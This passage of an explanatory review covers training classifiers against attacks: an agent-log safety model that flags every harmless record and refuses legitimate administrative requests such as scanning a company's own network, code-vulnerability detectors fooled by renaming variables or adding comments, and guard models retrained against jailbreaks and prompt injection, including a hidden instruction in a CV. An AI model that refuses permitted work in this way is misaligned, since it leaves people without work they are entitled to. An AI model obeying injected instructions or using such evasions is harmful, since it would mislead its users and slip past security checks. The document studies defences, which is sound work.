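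A closely related model behaves the same way without his data, which is a bigger difficulty. *AgentDoG* (2026) tested models on 500 records of agents at work, half of them safe. Untuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version of the model Cisco's developers started from, labeled none of the 250 safe records as safe. The AgentDoG team then fine-tuned it on agent records from a generated collection of more than 100,000. A follow-up from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), repeated this with about 1,000 training examples and a harder test. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

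| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Safe records cleared | Unsafe records caught |
|---|---|---|
| First test, untuned | 0 of 250 | 248 of 250 |
| First test, fine-tuned | 192 of 250 | 246 of 250 |
| Second test, untuned | about 8 of 503 | about 445 of 497 |
| Second test, fine-tuned on about 1,000 | about 305 of 503 | about 404 of 497 |

So V4's tendency to flag everything may predate Del Rosario's fine-tuning, and his data might only have failed to correct it. The comparison isn't exact, because many of the safe records contain an attack that the agent noticed and refused. That gives a cautious model some reason to flag them, while a software build contains no attack at all.

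The effect of fine-tuning depends on the starting model. Untuned Qwen2.5 7B, from Alibaba, had the opposite fault to Llama in the first test, clearing 199 of the 250 safe records but catching only 98 of the unsafe ones. After fine-tuning on the same data as Llama, it cleared 198 and caught 239. The training taught Qwen to catch unsafe records, whereas it had taught Llama to clear safe ones.

These results support the practical half of Del Rosario's argument, that suitable training data can repair the problem. In the second test, Llama caught fewer attacks but correctly cleared nearly 300 more safe records, far more than a shift in its threshold could explain. The developers scored a larger pool of examples by how strongly each would push the model towards correct verdicts and kept the best 1,000 or so. GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning for the examples. This training set was over 30 times the size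 of Del Rosario's last one, and every example dealt with the task under test, so the results give no reason to expect the same improvement from 30 quiz-style items.

Testing his explanation requires changing only the share of harmless records, which neither project did. *Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining* (2026) ran such a test on network traffic, keeping 160 samples of each attack type and varying the number of harmless samples. Its detector raised fewer false alarms as the number of harmless samples increased. But that detector classifies traffic by comparing it with stored samples, so adding samples helps it directly. A language model has no such store, so adding harmless logs could have a weaker effect.

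### Which round made the model suspicious

Del Rosario did not run the untuned model, V2 or V3 on the traces, so the effect of the 30 added examples on this task is unknown. If attack-heavy logs did damage, they most likely did it during V2's training, because about 5,200 of the examples processed then were synthetic logs, assuming random sampling. The 30 later examples included analysis of attack chains, but he mentions no harmless logs among them.

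V2 wrote code for three administrative requests that V4 refused, and this is the only hint that the last two rounds mattered. V4 declined to write the network scan partly because it might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against unauthorised access, but an administrator scanning a company's own network normally has authorisation. V4 also declined to extract access keys from configuration files and recommended a secrets manager, a program that stores keys safely. That advice is sound, but an administrator has to find the keys in the configuration files before moving them.

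In each case V4 treated a type of action as dangerous without the context needed to tell whether it was, much as it did with the software build. Del Rosario marked the refusals as correct, and none of his error categories covers refusing a legitimate request, so a model that refused everything would have no errors under this scheme.

The wording of training answers can affect how readily a model refuses. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B trained with 256 safety examples complied with 48% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests when the safety answers only stated a refusal, and with 71% when they only gave the reasons for refusing. The 256 examples are more than eight times as many as Del Rosario added, and he does not describe the wording of his answers.

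### The proposed retraining

Del Rosario's planned remedy, V5, would continue training on 80,000 benign and 80,000 malicious traces. He gives two sets of targets: a false positive rate of 30–50% with 75–85% of attacks caught, and a false positive rate below 35% with at least 95% caught. He would check the result on 2,000 held-out traces, with expert review, a great improvement on 30. But in the earlier example of a thousand traces with ten attacks, even a 35% false positive rate means about 350 false alarms.

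The plan also calls for only 500 to 1,000 steps. If the batch size stays at 8, V5 would process 4,000 to 8,000 traces, at most 5% of the 160,000 new ones. He would not need to generate that many for such a short run, and the result from *AgentDoG 1.5* suggests that a much smaller set could be worth trying first.

As an alternative, he proposes a library of more than 10,000 harmless workflows. A program would retrieve similar cases from it and show them to V4 along with each trace. The idea is reasonable, but it seems to conflict with his view of prompting. The retrieved cases would be part of V4's prompt, so if no prompt could change its verdicts, the library couldn't either.

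As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published results for V5 or a replication of the trace test. Del Rosario has released the 30 labelled traces, and running the untuned model, V2 and V3 on them would take little time. If the untuned model also flagged all 30, his attack-heavy data could not be the original cause. If V3 cleared some that V4 flagged, that would suggest the last round was responsible, though with only 15 benign traces the difference would have to be large to be convincing.

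## Training code-vulnerability detectors on disguised code

If attack-heavy data did teach Del Rosario's model to treat any log with several steps as suspicious, the model had learned a surface cue. Such cues are easier to study in source code, because a programmer can change how a function looks without changing what it does. Researchers have long tested vulnerability detectors on code altered this way. Some have also trained detectors on the altered code and checked whether this also helped with other kinds of alteration.

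The usual task is a yes-or-no question. The detector receives the text of one function, often in C, and decides whether it contains a vulnerability, such as a missing check on the length of an input. The names of the variables have no bearing on the right answer. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, give an example in which only one name changes:

```c
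static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer) { return buffer->offset == 0; }
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *queue)  { return queue->offset == 0; }
```

Both lines check whether a buffer is empty and behave identically when run. A detector built on CodeBERT, a small language model for code, classified only the first correctly.

Renaming a variable, inserting a comment and adding code that never runs are all behaviour-preserving rewrites. Functions rewritten this way count as attack inputs here because someone could use them to get vulnerable code past an automated check. Programmers also make such edits every day for innocent reasons.

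### Training on one rewrite and testing on another

Earlier studies found that rewriting the test code lowers a detector's score, and that training on similarly rewritten code raises it again. The detector might have learned to ignore irrelevant text, or it might only have got used to one kind of rewrite. Risse and Böhme (2023) ran a comparison that distinguishes between these explanations in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*.

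They fine-tuned six published detectors, all based on small language models for code, on two datasets, CodeXGLUE (21,000 training functions) and VulDeePecker (128,000). Ten rewrites each changed the code in one way, and an eleventh applied one of the ten at random to each function. The table gives the average change in accuracy compared with ordinary training and ordinary test code.

| Condition | CodeXGLUE | VulDeePecker |
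|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training and test code | 65.7% accuracy | 97.3% accuracy |
| Rewrite in the test code only | −2.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Same rewrite in training and test code | −0.7 points | −0.2 points |
| Different rewrites in training and test code | −3.2 points | −1.0 points |

On CodeXGLUE's 2,700 test functions, the rewrites caused about 68 extra errors. Training on the same rewrite cut that to about 19, while training on a different one raised it to about 86. The average losses are small, but the detectors had little skill to begin with. About 54% of CodeXGLUE's functions are harmless, so a program that labeled every function harmless would come within 12 percentage points of the detectors' accuracy.

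For all six detectors on both datasets, accuracy on rewritten code was lower after training on a different rewrite than after ordinary training. An extra loss of 0.7 points would mean little for one detector, but it is harder to dismiss when accuracy was lower in all twelve comparisons.

Some rewrites lowered the detectors' scores by far more than the average. Extra white space had almost no effect, but adding a call to a new dummy function lowered scores by 2 to 18 points, depending on the detector, and pasting in a piece of training code as a comment lowered them by 2 to 11.5 points. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so a detector whose output changes when one is added is probably matching familiar text.

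Risse and Böhme rewrote all of the training data, so the detectors in this comparison never trained on ordinary code and might have done worse for that reason alone. In an appendix, they therefore measured how much each detector's performance dropped between ordinary test code and test code with an unfamiliar rewrite. The drops were much like those of detectors with ordinary training, so training on one rewrite had given almost no protection against the others.

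Training on a variety of rewrites restored some of the lost accuracy. In a further experiment, each training function received one of nine rewrites at random, and the test code received the tenth. Accuracy was higher than after training on a single different rewrite but lower than after training on the one used in the test. Risse and Böhme had expected this because some of their rewrites resemble each other. Several add comments, for example, so when one of these is left out, the detector still trains on similar ones.

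This is the paper's most encouraging result for anyone who writes small training sets, but the paper used far more examples. Spreading nine rewrites over 21,000 functions gives more than 2,000 examples of each, while a set of 30 functions would have about three of each.

### Repairing errors from one attack

Yang and colleagues took the renaming example from their attack program, ALERT, which searches for natural-looking variable names that make a model change its answer. ALERT succeeded on 54% of the functions that a CodeBERT vulnerability detector had classified correctly, and on 77% for GraphCodeBERT, a related model.

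They then used ALERT to create up to one adversarial example for each training function, added these to the original data and fine-tuned both models again. This probably added more than 10,000 examples for vulnerability detection. They tested the retrained models on two sets of examples that had fooled the original models, one from ALERT and the other from an older generator called MHM. They did the same for clone detection (recognising whether two pieces of code do the same thing) and for identifying a program's author.

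| Task | Model | Correct on ALERT's examples | Correct on MHM's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 88.1% | 80.5% |
| Vulnerability detection | GraphCodeBERT | 89.0% | 80.8% |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 87.3% | 59.3% |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 91.7% | 48.3% |
| Authorship | CodeBERT | 87.4% | 63.9% |
| Authorship | GraphCodeBERT | 96.2% | 98.7% |

In five of the six rows, the models did better on examples from the generator that had supplied their training data. The widest gap was for clone detection with GraphCodeBERT, but it is also among the least certain, because MHM had fooled that model only 3% of the time, which left few examples to test.

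The 80% result on another generator's vulnerability examples shows that the repair extends to a different way of choosing among the same variable names. Both generators only rename variables, and for this comparison Yang and colleagues had MHM choose its new names from ALERT's own pool. The comparison did not test inserted comments or reordered parameters, where Risse and Böhme found no transfer.

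The 0% starting point also makes the retraining look more effective than it was. The old models scored 0% on these examples because only examples they had misclassified were collected. Almost any retraining would fix some of these errors, since even a new random seed changes some answers. Without a matched control retrained on additional ordinary functions, we can't tell how much of the 88% came from the adversarial examples.

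Yang and colleagues also tested the retrained models on attacks made before the retraining. A real attacker would run ALERT again on the retrained model and look for variable names that fool it.

### Vulnerable functions and their repaired versions

A detector could do well on every test so far by ignoring small changes to the text. For example, one that flagged every function as vulnerable would never change its verdict. Risse and Böhme's other experiment guards against this by using small changes that alter the right answer. They paired about 13,100 vulnerable functions from CodeXGLUE with the same functions after programmers had repaired them, and tested the detectors on both.

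Detectors with ordinary training averaged 43.4% on these pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing, and the best reached 52.7%. Training on pairs instead raised the average to 59.8%, but those detectors scored only 55.9% on the ordinary test, about ten points lower than detectors with ordinary training.

Scores below 50% are strange, because a detector that couldn't distinguish the two versions would get half of them right. CodeBERT's 29.4% means it flagged repaired functions 41 percentage points more often than vulnerable ones, so reversing its predictions would have produced a fairly good detector. Risse and Böhme do not explain this. They took the vulnerable functions from an existing dataset and the repaired ones from the projects' repositories, so the two groups may differ in some incidental way, such as formatting. But if the difference were obvious, the detectors trained on pairs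 should have learned it and scored far above 60%.

Some of the labels are also wrong. Risse and Böhme checked 100 of the functions labeled vulnerable in the dataset. They could confirm only 68, found 23 harmless, and couldn't decide on the other 9. Wrong labels lower the best achievable score, but they can't explain why no detector did much better than guessing.

### Pairs and large language models

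The largest detector in these experiments had 222 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune five models with seven or eight billion weights, including Llama 3.1 8B. They built two training sets of about 40,000 functions with the same vulnerable examples. The harmless functions were repaired versions of the vulnerable ones in one set and unrelated functions in the other.

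After training on unrelated harmless functions, the models scored 75% to 82% on new data of the same kind. On repaired functions, they raised false alarms 94% to 95% of the time. Their accuracy was about 58%, and since 56% of the functions in that dataset are vulnerable, flagging everything would have done nearly as well. Training on the repaired versions reduced the false alarm rate to between 46% and 68%, but accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%. The models mostly flagged less code, and did not get much better at distinguishing vulnerable functions from repaired ones.

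Huang and colleagues also trained versions that explain their reasoning before they answer, using explanations written by a stronger model. For Llama, trained on the unrelated functions, this cut false alarms on repaired code from 94% to 65%, but it also cut the share of vulnerabilities found from 97% to 69%. Because both rates fell by nearly the same amount, it looks more like the model became less likely to flag any code than better at telling vulnerable code from repaired code.

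Other recent tests give credit for a pair only if both verdicts are right. Two independent coin flips would earn that credit 25% of the time.

- In *MiST* (2026), models with 8 and 32 billion weights, fine-tuned on a dataset of real C and C++ functions called PrimeVul, got between 2.8% and 21.3% of its pairs right.
- *AEGIS* (2026) describes a system that gathers evidence and audits its own verdicts. It got 122 of 435 PrimeVul pairs right, or 28%, where fine-tuned versions of CodeBERT and similar small models got six or fewer.
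- Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, ran 200 of Risse and Böhme's own pairs through seven models without fine-tuning them. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, got 8% to 15% right.

Most of these scores are below a coin flip's because the models usually label both versions the same. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of a larger set of 1,000 pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore score each model by the share of pairs it gets right minus the share it gets exactly backwards, so a coin flip scores zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.16. Seven open models with security tuning scored between −0.03 and 0.04, so specialised training had given them practically no ability to recognise a repair.

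The models' internal activity may contain information that their answers don't reflect. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six open models. Given a vulnerable and a repaired version of similar length, the classifier ranked the vulnerable one higher in 78% of pairs, while the models' own verdicts did so in 50% to 57%. This fits the idea that fine-tuning could help a model use information it already contains. But the classifier relied on code that repairs tend to add, and a simple comparison of the words in the code got 64%, so part of the classifier's accuracy may come from another surface cue.

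### Rewrites and large language models

Larger models are still sensitive to code rewriting. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) cites six studies in which performance fell after changes such as renaming or reformatting. *LLMxCPG* (2025) reports a partial exception, a fine-tuned model whose robustness varied between datasets. On PrimeVul, the rewrites made it find more vulnerabilities but also raise more false alarms.

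Huang and colleagues applied seven rewrites to their test code but did not change the training code. The F1 scores of models that answered directly fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points, while models that reasoned first lost only about one point. This is the best evidence so far that reasoning before answering can reduce a model's dependence on surface cues. However, the models that reasoned first started with lower scores, so they had less room to fall.

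Frontier models have the same problem on a harder task. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to search whole programs for a vulnerability and prove they had found one. Across nine pairings of a model with agent software, the average success rate was 32.8% on the original code, 26.9% after classic rewrites like Risse and Böhme's, and 19.1% after rewrites modelled on changes programmers make in real projects, such as moving repeated code into a separate function. Some of those changes may make code harder for anyone to follow, so reliance on surface cues may not explain the whole drop.

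Zhu and colleagues argue that adding rewritten code to the training data is not an effective remedy, because frontier models have already trained on a lot of real code in many versions. But they trained no models, and seeing different versions of code in ordinary training is not the same as being trained to give the original and rewritten code the same verdict.

*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) reports the closest attempt at such training. Sun, Oprea and Wong fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on five kinds of rewrite and, unlike in the ALERT experiment, ran new attacks against the retrained model. It resisted four kinds better than before and one kind much worse. It also found 25% of the vulnerabilities in unaltered code, down from 31%. Because the training data included all five kinds, the experiment can't show how the model would handle a kind of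 rewrite it wasn't trained on.

No one appears to have repeated Risse and Böhme's central comparison, training on one kind of rewrite and testing on another, with a large language model. The nearest equivalents are in other areas, such as prompt injection, where researchers keep whole families of attacks out of training, and PowerShell scripts, where a security-tuned classifier missed rewritten commands. Much larger models are still sensitive to rewritten code and still fail on repaired functions, but the evidence that training on one kind of rewrite does not protect against another still comes from small models.

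Training on 21,000 rewritten functions did not make those small detectors robust to other kinds of rewrite. Thirty might be enough for a larger model if it had already learned that names and comments don't matter and fine-tuning only had to make it apply this. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning ten copies of the larger model, each on 30 functions altered with a different one of Risse and Böhme's ten basic rewrites, and testing each copy on the other nine rewrites.

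## Blocking a new jailbreak after seeing one example of it

The code detectors had thousands of rewritten functions to learn from, but a company defending a chatbot against a new jailbreak may have only one example, the one somebody just used successfully.

Many companies screen prompts with a guard model, also called an input classifier. This is a separate and usually smaller model that labels each prompt safe or unsafe, so the system can block unsafe ones before the chatbot answers. Developers can retrain the guard without changing the chatbot. The hard examples in its training data are attack inputs, unlike Del Rosario's quiz-style items.

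*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic test of whether a defence can learn to block a new kind of jailbreak from a handful of observed attacks.

### Six strategies and five defences

Their benchmark uses six published jailbreak strategies, such as writing a request in a cipher or leading up to it over several turns of conversation. They ran each strategy on 100 harmful requests to produce the attacks a defender might observe, and on another 100 to produce test attacks. For a harder test, they altered each strategy, for instance by switching ciphers, and ran the altered version on 100 more requests.

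The guard was Llama Guard 2, a model from Meta with eight billion weights. It protected three chat models in turn: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the observed attacks:

- fine-tuning the guard on them
- putting the five most similar known attacks in the guard's prompt
- training a simple classifier on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the prompts
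- having a language model write text-matching rules
- having a language model write a reminder about safety to append to the user's prompt

Fine-tuning the guard stopped the most attacks on both tests. The text-matching rules also cut familiar attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered versions, as expected of a defence that only recognises wording.

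### One attack becomes a thousand

The fine-tuning method has four steps:

1. The developer observes a successful attack.
2. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, summarises the attack's strategy and then writes a new prompt that applies it to a different harmful request. It makes 1,000 attempts per strategy. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation.
3. The developer adds an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and fine-tunes the guard on everything once, using LoRA.
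4. The developer adjusts the guard's threshold so that the system refuses about as many harmless requests as before.

With six strategies, the training set holds about 6,000 attacks and 6,000 harmless prompts. (For GPT-4o it holds about 5,000 of each, because one strategy never worked on that model.) At a batch size of 32, the guard processes the 12,000 examples in about 375 training steps. That is three times as many examples as Del Rosario's model processed in its last round. So the method helps a developer who has seen few attacks, but it doesn't show that a guard can learn from a tiny training set.

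After one observed attack per strategy, the success rate fell by 99.6% on attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on the altered versions.

These are relative reductions, so they don't show how often the attacks worked in the first place. Another of the study's results allows an estimate. After the full procedure, about 1.3% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over both tests. If a is the original success rate of the familiar attacks and b that of the altered ones, then roughly:

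(0.004 × a + 0.064 × b) / 2 = 0.013

Since a is between 0 and 1, b must be between 34% and 41%. The success rate of the altered attacks therefore fell from more than a third to about 2.5%. This is approximate because it assumes that Peng and colleagues averaged all three figures in the same way.

Attack success rates kept falling with 5 and 25 observed attacks per strategy, but the rate for familiar attacks was already close to zero after one example.

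The altered attacks are still close variants of the observed ones. Peng and colleagues did not test whether the guard's training transfers to a held-out attack family. Such a test, like Risse and Böhme's test of unfamiliar rewrites, would involve training the guard on five strategies and testing it on the sixth.

### Variety and repetition

In a side experiment, Peng and colleagues varied the number of attempts at generating variants from 0 to 1,000 per strategy, repeating data as needed to keep the training set the same size. With no variants, the guard trained on one attack per strategy, repeated about a thousand times. About 12% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 1.3% when it trained on the full set of variants.

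If the familiar attacks originally worked about as often as the altered ones, then training on six distinct attacks had already prevented about two thirds of the successes. That is encouraging for anyone with only a few dozen examples. But the guard only had to choose between two labels, and it also trained on thousands of different harmless prompts. The test attacks also used the same strategies as the training attacks.

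Those harmless prompts may explain part of the result. Llama Guard 2 had probably never been trained on WildChat, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. Once a guard has learned what ordinary chats look like, its developer can make it stricter about everything else without making it refuse more ordinary chats. A matched control would train the guard on the same chats and on plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. Without that control, it is unclear how much the six attacks contributed.

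The number of generated variants mattered more than their quality. Replacing the weakest generator (8 billion parameters) with the strongest (405 billion) reduced the fine-tuned guard's remaining failures by about 40%, though the gains were uneven as generator capability increased. The other defences gained little from better generators, but more variants roughly halved the number of attacks that got past the text-matching rules and the embedding classifier.

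Some variants no longer contained the harmful request. One that should have asked for bomb-making instructions asked instead for a device to warn a community of an emergency. Labelling such a prompt as an attack teaches the guard to block a harmless request.

### The cost in harmless requests

Refusals on WildChat rose only slightly after fine-tuning, but this was an easy test. The guard had trained on prompts from the same collection, and Peng and colleagues had set its threshold to keep refusals level. The prompts had also passed filters for inappropriate content, so few of them looked like attacks.

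Anthropic, which develops Claude and employs Peng, later tested proliferation on about 16,000 prompts that outside testers had written in an earlier exercise to get past its guards (*AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, 2025). It split the prompts by date, generated variants of the earlier half, and trained a new guard on those variants. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. False positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, though Anthropic expects that adding harmless material on advanced biology would probably reduce this.

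Splitting the prompts by date is closer to a guard's real situation than splitting them at random. But the developer had already observed about 8,000 prompts, and many testers probably used similar methods in both halves. The result therefore supports proliferation as a method but is only weak evidence about learning from a single example.

A real case came in June 2026, after Amazon researchers used a single technique to get past the guards on Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, and have it identify software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new guard that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for how many more it flags, or for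 how often it blocks altered versions of the technique, which would have been the more interesting test.

Later updates made the guards more permissive. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology guard in August and retrained it. Anthropic found that the guard still generally caught harmful content and that interventions on biology questions had dropped by about 85%. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity. Anthropic had deliberately made its guards broad at launch, so these reductions don't measure how many false alarms the June fix added. They do show that further work on a guard can remove many of its false alarms.

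Even a low refusal rate can be a problem for a system with millions of users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an earlier Anthropic system that refused 0.38% of production traffic and needed 23% more computation. The refusals and the added computation together limited its use.

### Retraining loops with a release test

Some developers therefore release a retrained guard only if it passes a test for both missed attacks and false alarms. In a 2026 talk listed by the security conference organiser SecWest, Rajesh Khanna Bolloju describes AI agents that continually attack a guard. Attacks confirmed to have got past the guard go into the next training set, along with harmless prompts that it wrongly blocked. A new version ships only if it catches at least as many attacks as before and its false positives stay within a fixed limit.

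Sangfor, a Chinese security company, runs a similar loop in production. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how it works. Staff confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples. Language models turn these into about 4,000 training rows, half harmful and half harmless, and the system keeps 50% to 70% of them. It then retrains a small guard with 1.7 billion weights and acts on the guard's F1 score, here out of 100:

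- If the score on the new threat is below 90, it generates new data.
- If the score is at least 95 and no earlier threat has lost more than 5 points, it releases the guard.
- Otherwise, it gives the guard a further round of training by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts, and tests it again.

After two failures, a person takes over. Between April and June 2026, the loop dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text. For the six threats that Ming and colleagues studied in detail, a round took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did the work by hand.

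The harmless rows correct a weakness in Peng and colleagues' recipe, where the harmless half of the data was ordinary chat. A guard trained that way could learn that any cipher or odd format means an attack. When Sangfor's guard had to learn about harmful requests disguised in classical Chinese, the system also rewrote harmless requests that way, so the style alone did not indicate an attack.

Ming and colleagues scored every version of the guard on all six threats, including those it had not yet trained on, which shows how far each round's training carried over to later threats.

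| Threat, in order of training | Original guard | Just before its own round | After its own round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese rewriting | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

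Five rounds of added training data on other threats raised the F1 score for requests disguised in mathematical notation by 10.7 points. The next round targeted those requests and raised the score by another 28.3 points. Every round added at least 2,000 rows, so the earlier rounds are a rough control for the effect of more training data. Most of the improvement appears to have come from data about the specific threat.

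Training against one threat carried over well to other attacks of the same kind. Ming and colleagues also tested the guard on other researchers' published attacks, which used the same three disguises but had not appeared in training. In the round on each disguise, the score on the published attack rose from 74.8 to 94.0 for classical Chinese, from 88.6 to 98.0 for role-play and from 77.3 to 92.4 for mathematical notation. Risse and Böhme's results on code were much the same.

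In the same loop, guards trained only on hard examples did worse than guards trained on a mix of hard and easier ones. Ming and colleagues count a row as hard if the old guard got it wrong at least once in eight tries or answered with low confidence. For gambling, training on the 2,080 hard rows alone gave an F1 score of 90.1, and the guard blocked 8.8% of harmless requests. Adding 660 easier rows raised the score to 98.6 and cut that rate to 1.5%. For role-play, 1,674 hard rows gave a score of 89.4, and adding 561 easier ones raised it to 98.4. Neither guard trained only on hard rows reached the 95 needed for release. The mixed sets were also larger, but a few hundred extra rows seem too few to explain gains of eight or nine points.

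An F1 threshold limits false alarms rather loosely. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a guard that caught every attack and blocked one harmless request in ten would have an F1 score of 95.2 and pass. That guard could still fail Bolloju's separate limit on false positives. Del Rosario's V4, which cleared none of the 15 harmless logs, would have failed under either rule.

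### New attacks and attackers who adapt

All of these methods depend on somebody noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can detect it after the fact. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied how a detector performs when no one labels new attacks for it, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

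Retraining the detector every week on its own labels, without new human labels, cut its overall miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, with one false alarm per thousand harmless queries. This works because jailbreaks shared online tend to change gradually. It fails on completely new attacks, presumably because the detector labels them harmless and trains on its own mistake. For those, Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that checks whether a suspicious prompt makes a chatbot answer questions it would normally refuse. The monitor found some attacks the detector had missed, but raised too many false alarms to supply training labels automatically.

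Another approach is to look for prompts unlike anything in the training data. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a guard that does this and updates itself with LoRA, described in *AdaptiveGuard*. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against each new attack, and still had an F1 score of 85% on ordinary prompts afterwards. But when Ming and colleagues tried it on Sangfor's threats, neither kind of misinformation triggered an update, because the wording was ordinary and only the subject was new.

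Attackers who know about a defence can also adapt to it. Peng and colleagues generated their test attacks in advance, and warn that someone who understood the method might design attacks around it. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a guard against an attack program that keeps developing new strategies. The guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine benchmarks, though that figure doesn't count false alarms. *Rapid Poison* shows that retraining also creates a risk, because attackers can corrupt the generated training data and make the new guard block harmless requests or miss attacks.

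Anthropic can train a new guard in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, but releasing it can take days. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute needed only six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on many kinds of harmful request. Peng and colleagues accept that some attacks will succeed before the guard is updated, and recommend relying on rapid response only where a single harmful answer can't do much damage.

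## Training on some prompt-injection attacks and testing on others

In a prompt injection, a model obeys instructions hidden in somebody else's text. This is possible because software puts that text into the same prompt as the developer's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a recruiter's program that asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. If the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model may obey. Unlike a jailbreak, this attack doesn't require a malicious user, and the user may never find out about it.

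David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, suspects that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, because a language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. He also warns against filters that block known attack phrases, since attackers can endlessly reword their attacks. Training on known attacks could fail for the same reason if the model learns only their wording.

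### A model that picks an option

*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) tested this on Laya, an open model with 421 million weights. Laya receives a text, a question and a list of named options with short descriptions, and returns a probability for each option. A company might use it to send support tickets to the right department. It writes no text, so an attacker can only shift probability from one option to another. That may be enough to do harm, because software can act on the answer without anyone reading the ticket.

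Khan and P, who work at Intel, attacked Laya on 566 test items with between 3 and 12 options each. They sorted their attacks into families and allowed only four of these into the training data of their main experiment:

- orders to choose a particular option, in five wordings
- the option's name on its own or laid out like a label, in five forms
- character noise, such as typos, look-alike letters and invisible characters
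- harmless boilerplate before or after the text

Nine other attack families appeared only in testing. Three add sentences to the text: new wordings of the orders, imitations of a chatbot's reply, and claims that someone has already confirmed the answer. The other six include decoy options, edits to the option descriptions, orders in disguised spelling, other character tricks, and long blocks of added text.

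They scored each attack only on items that the model answered correctly without it. An attack that promotes an option succeeds if the model picks that option. Character tricks and boilerplate don't promote an option, so they succeed if the model no longer gives the right answer.

### The 109 injection rows

One of the models they attacked was their own earlier fine-tune of Laya, trained for four epochs on 2,818 rows, 109 of which contain a sentence meant to steer the answer. Those 109 rows are the study's closest case to a set of a few dozen, though they are still more than three times as many as in Del Rosario's set. The table shows attack success rates with 95% intervals.

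| Attack | Released Laya | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| New wordings of orders | 59.3% [55.5, 63.0] | 36.3% [33.0, 39.7] |
| Claims of confirmation | 62.5% [58.8, 66.4] | 37.5% [34.2, 41.1] |
| Decoy options | 24.2% [21.6, 27.0] | 10.6% [8.9, 12.2] |
| Held-out character tricks | 36.2% [34.1, 38.2] | 34.9% [32.9, 36.8] |

The improvement on sentences is too large to be due to chance. When Khan and P repeated the fine-tuning with another random seed, the success rates changed by an average of only 1.1 points per family.

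But they rightly do not credit it to the 109 rows. The released model had trained on none of the 2,818 rows, so the comparison also measures the effect of the other 2,709, which are ordinary examples of the task. Those examples probably did much to raise accuracy on unattacked items from 74.7% to 87.1%, and a model that knows its task better may also be harder to mislead.

Two other results suggest that ordinary rows were partly responsible for the drop in attack success. Attacks with decoy options succeeded less than half as often as before, although the 109 rows contain steering sentences in the text, not extra options. When Khan and P added non-English rows to the same training data, the success rate of false claims of confirmation fell again, from 37.5% to 15.1%, and they mention no new injections among those rows.

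The released model also often behaved like a keyword matcher. A sentence denying that an option was the answer still made Laya choose that option on 31.9% of items, compared with 3.4% after fine-tuning. Ordinary examples could plausibly teach a model to read negations, so measuring what the 109 rows contributed would require repeating the training with 109 ordinary rows in their place.

### 761 attacked rows and their control

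Khan and P ran that kind of comparison for a larger set. They trained six models, each starting again from the released model, on the 2,818 rows plus 761 more. For the control model, the extra rows were unchanged copies of existing ones. For the other five, the same copies had attacks added, either from one of the four training families or from all four in turn. The recipe, seed and number of rows stayed the same, so the attacks were the only difference.

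After the model trained on all four families, the success rate of the three held-out sentence families, which it had never trained on, fell from 33.4% to 3.4%. The combined success rate of held-out character tricks and boilerplate fell only from 25.4% to 20.2%.

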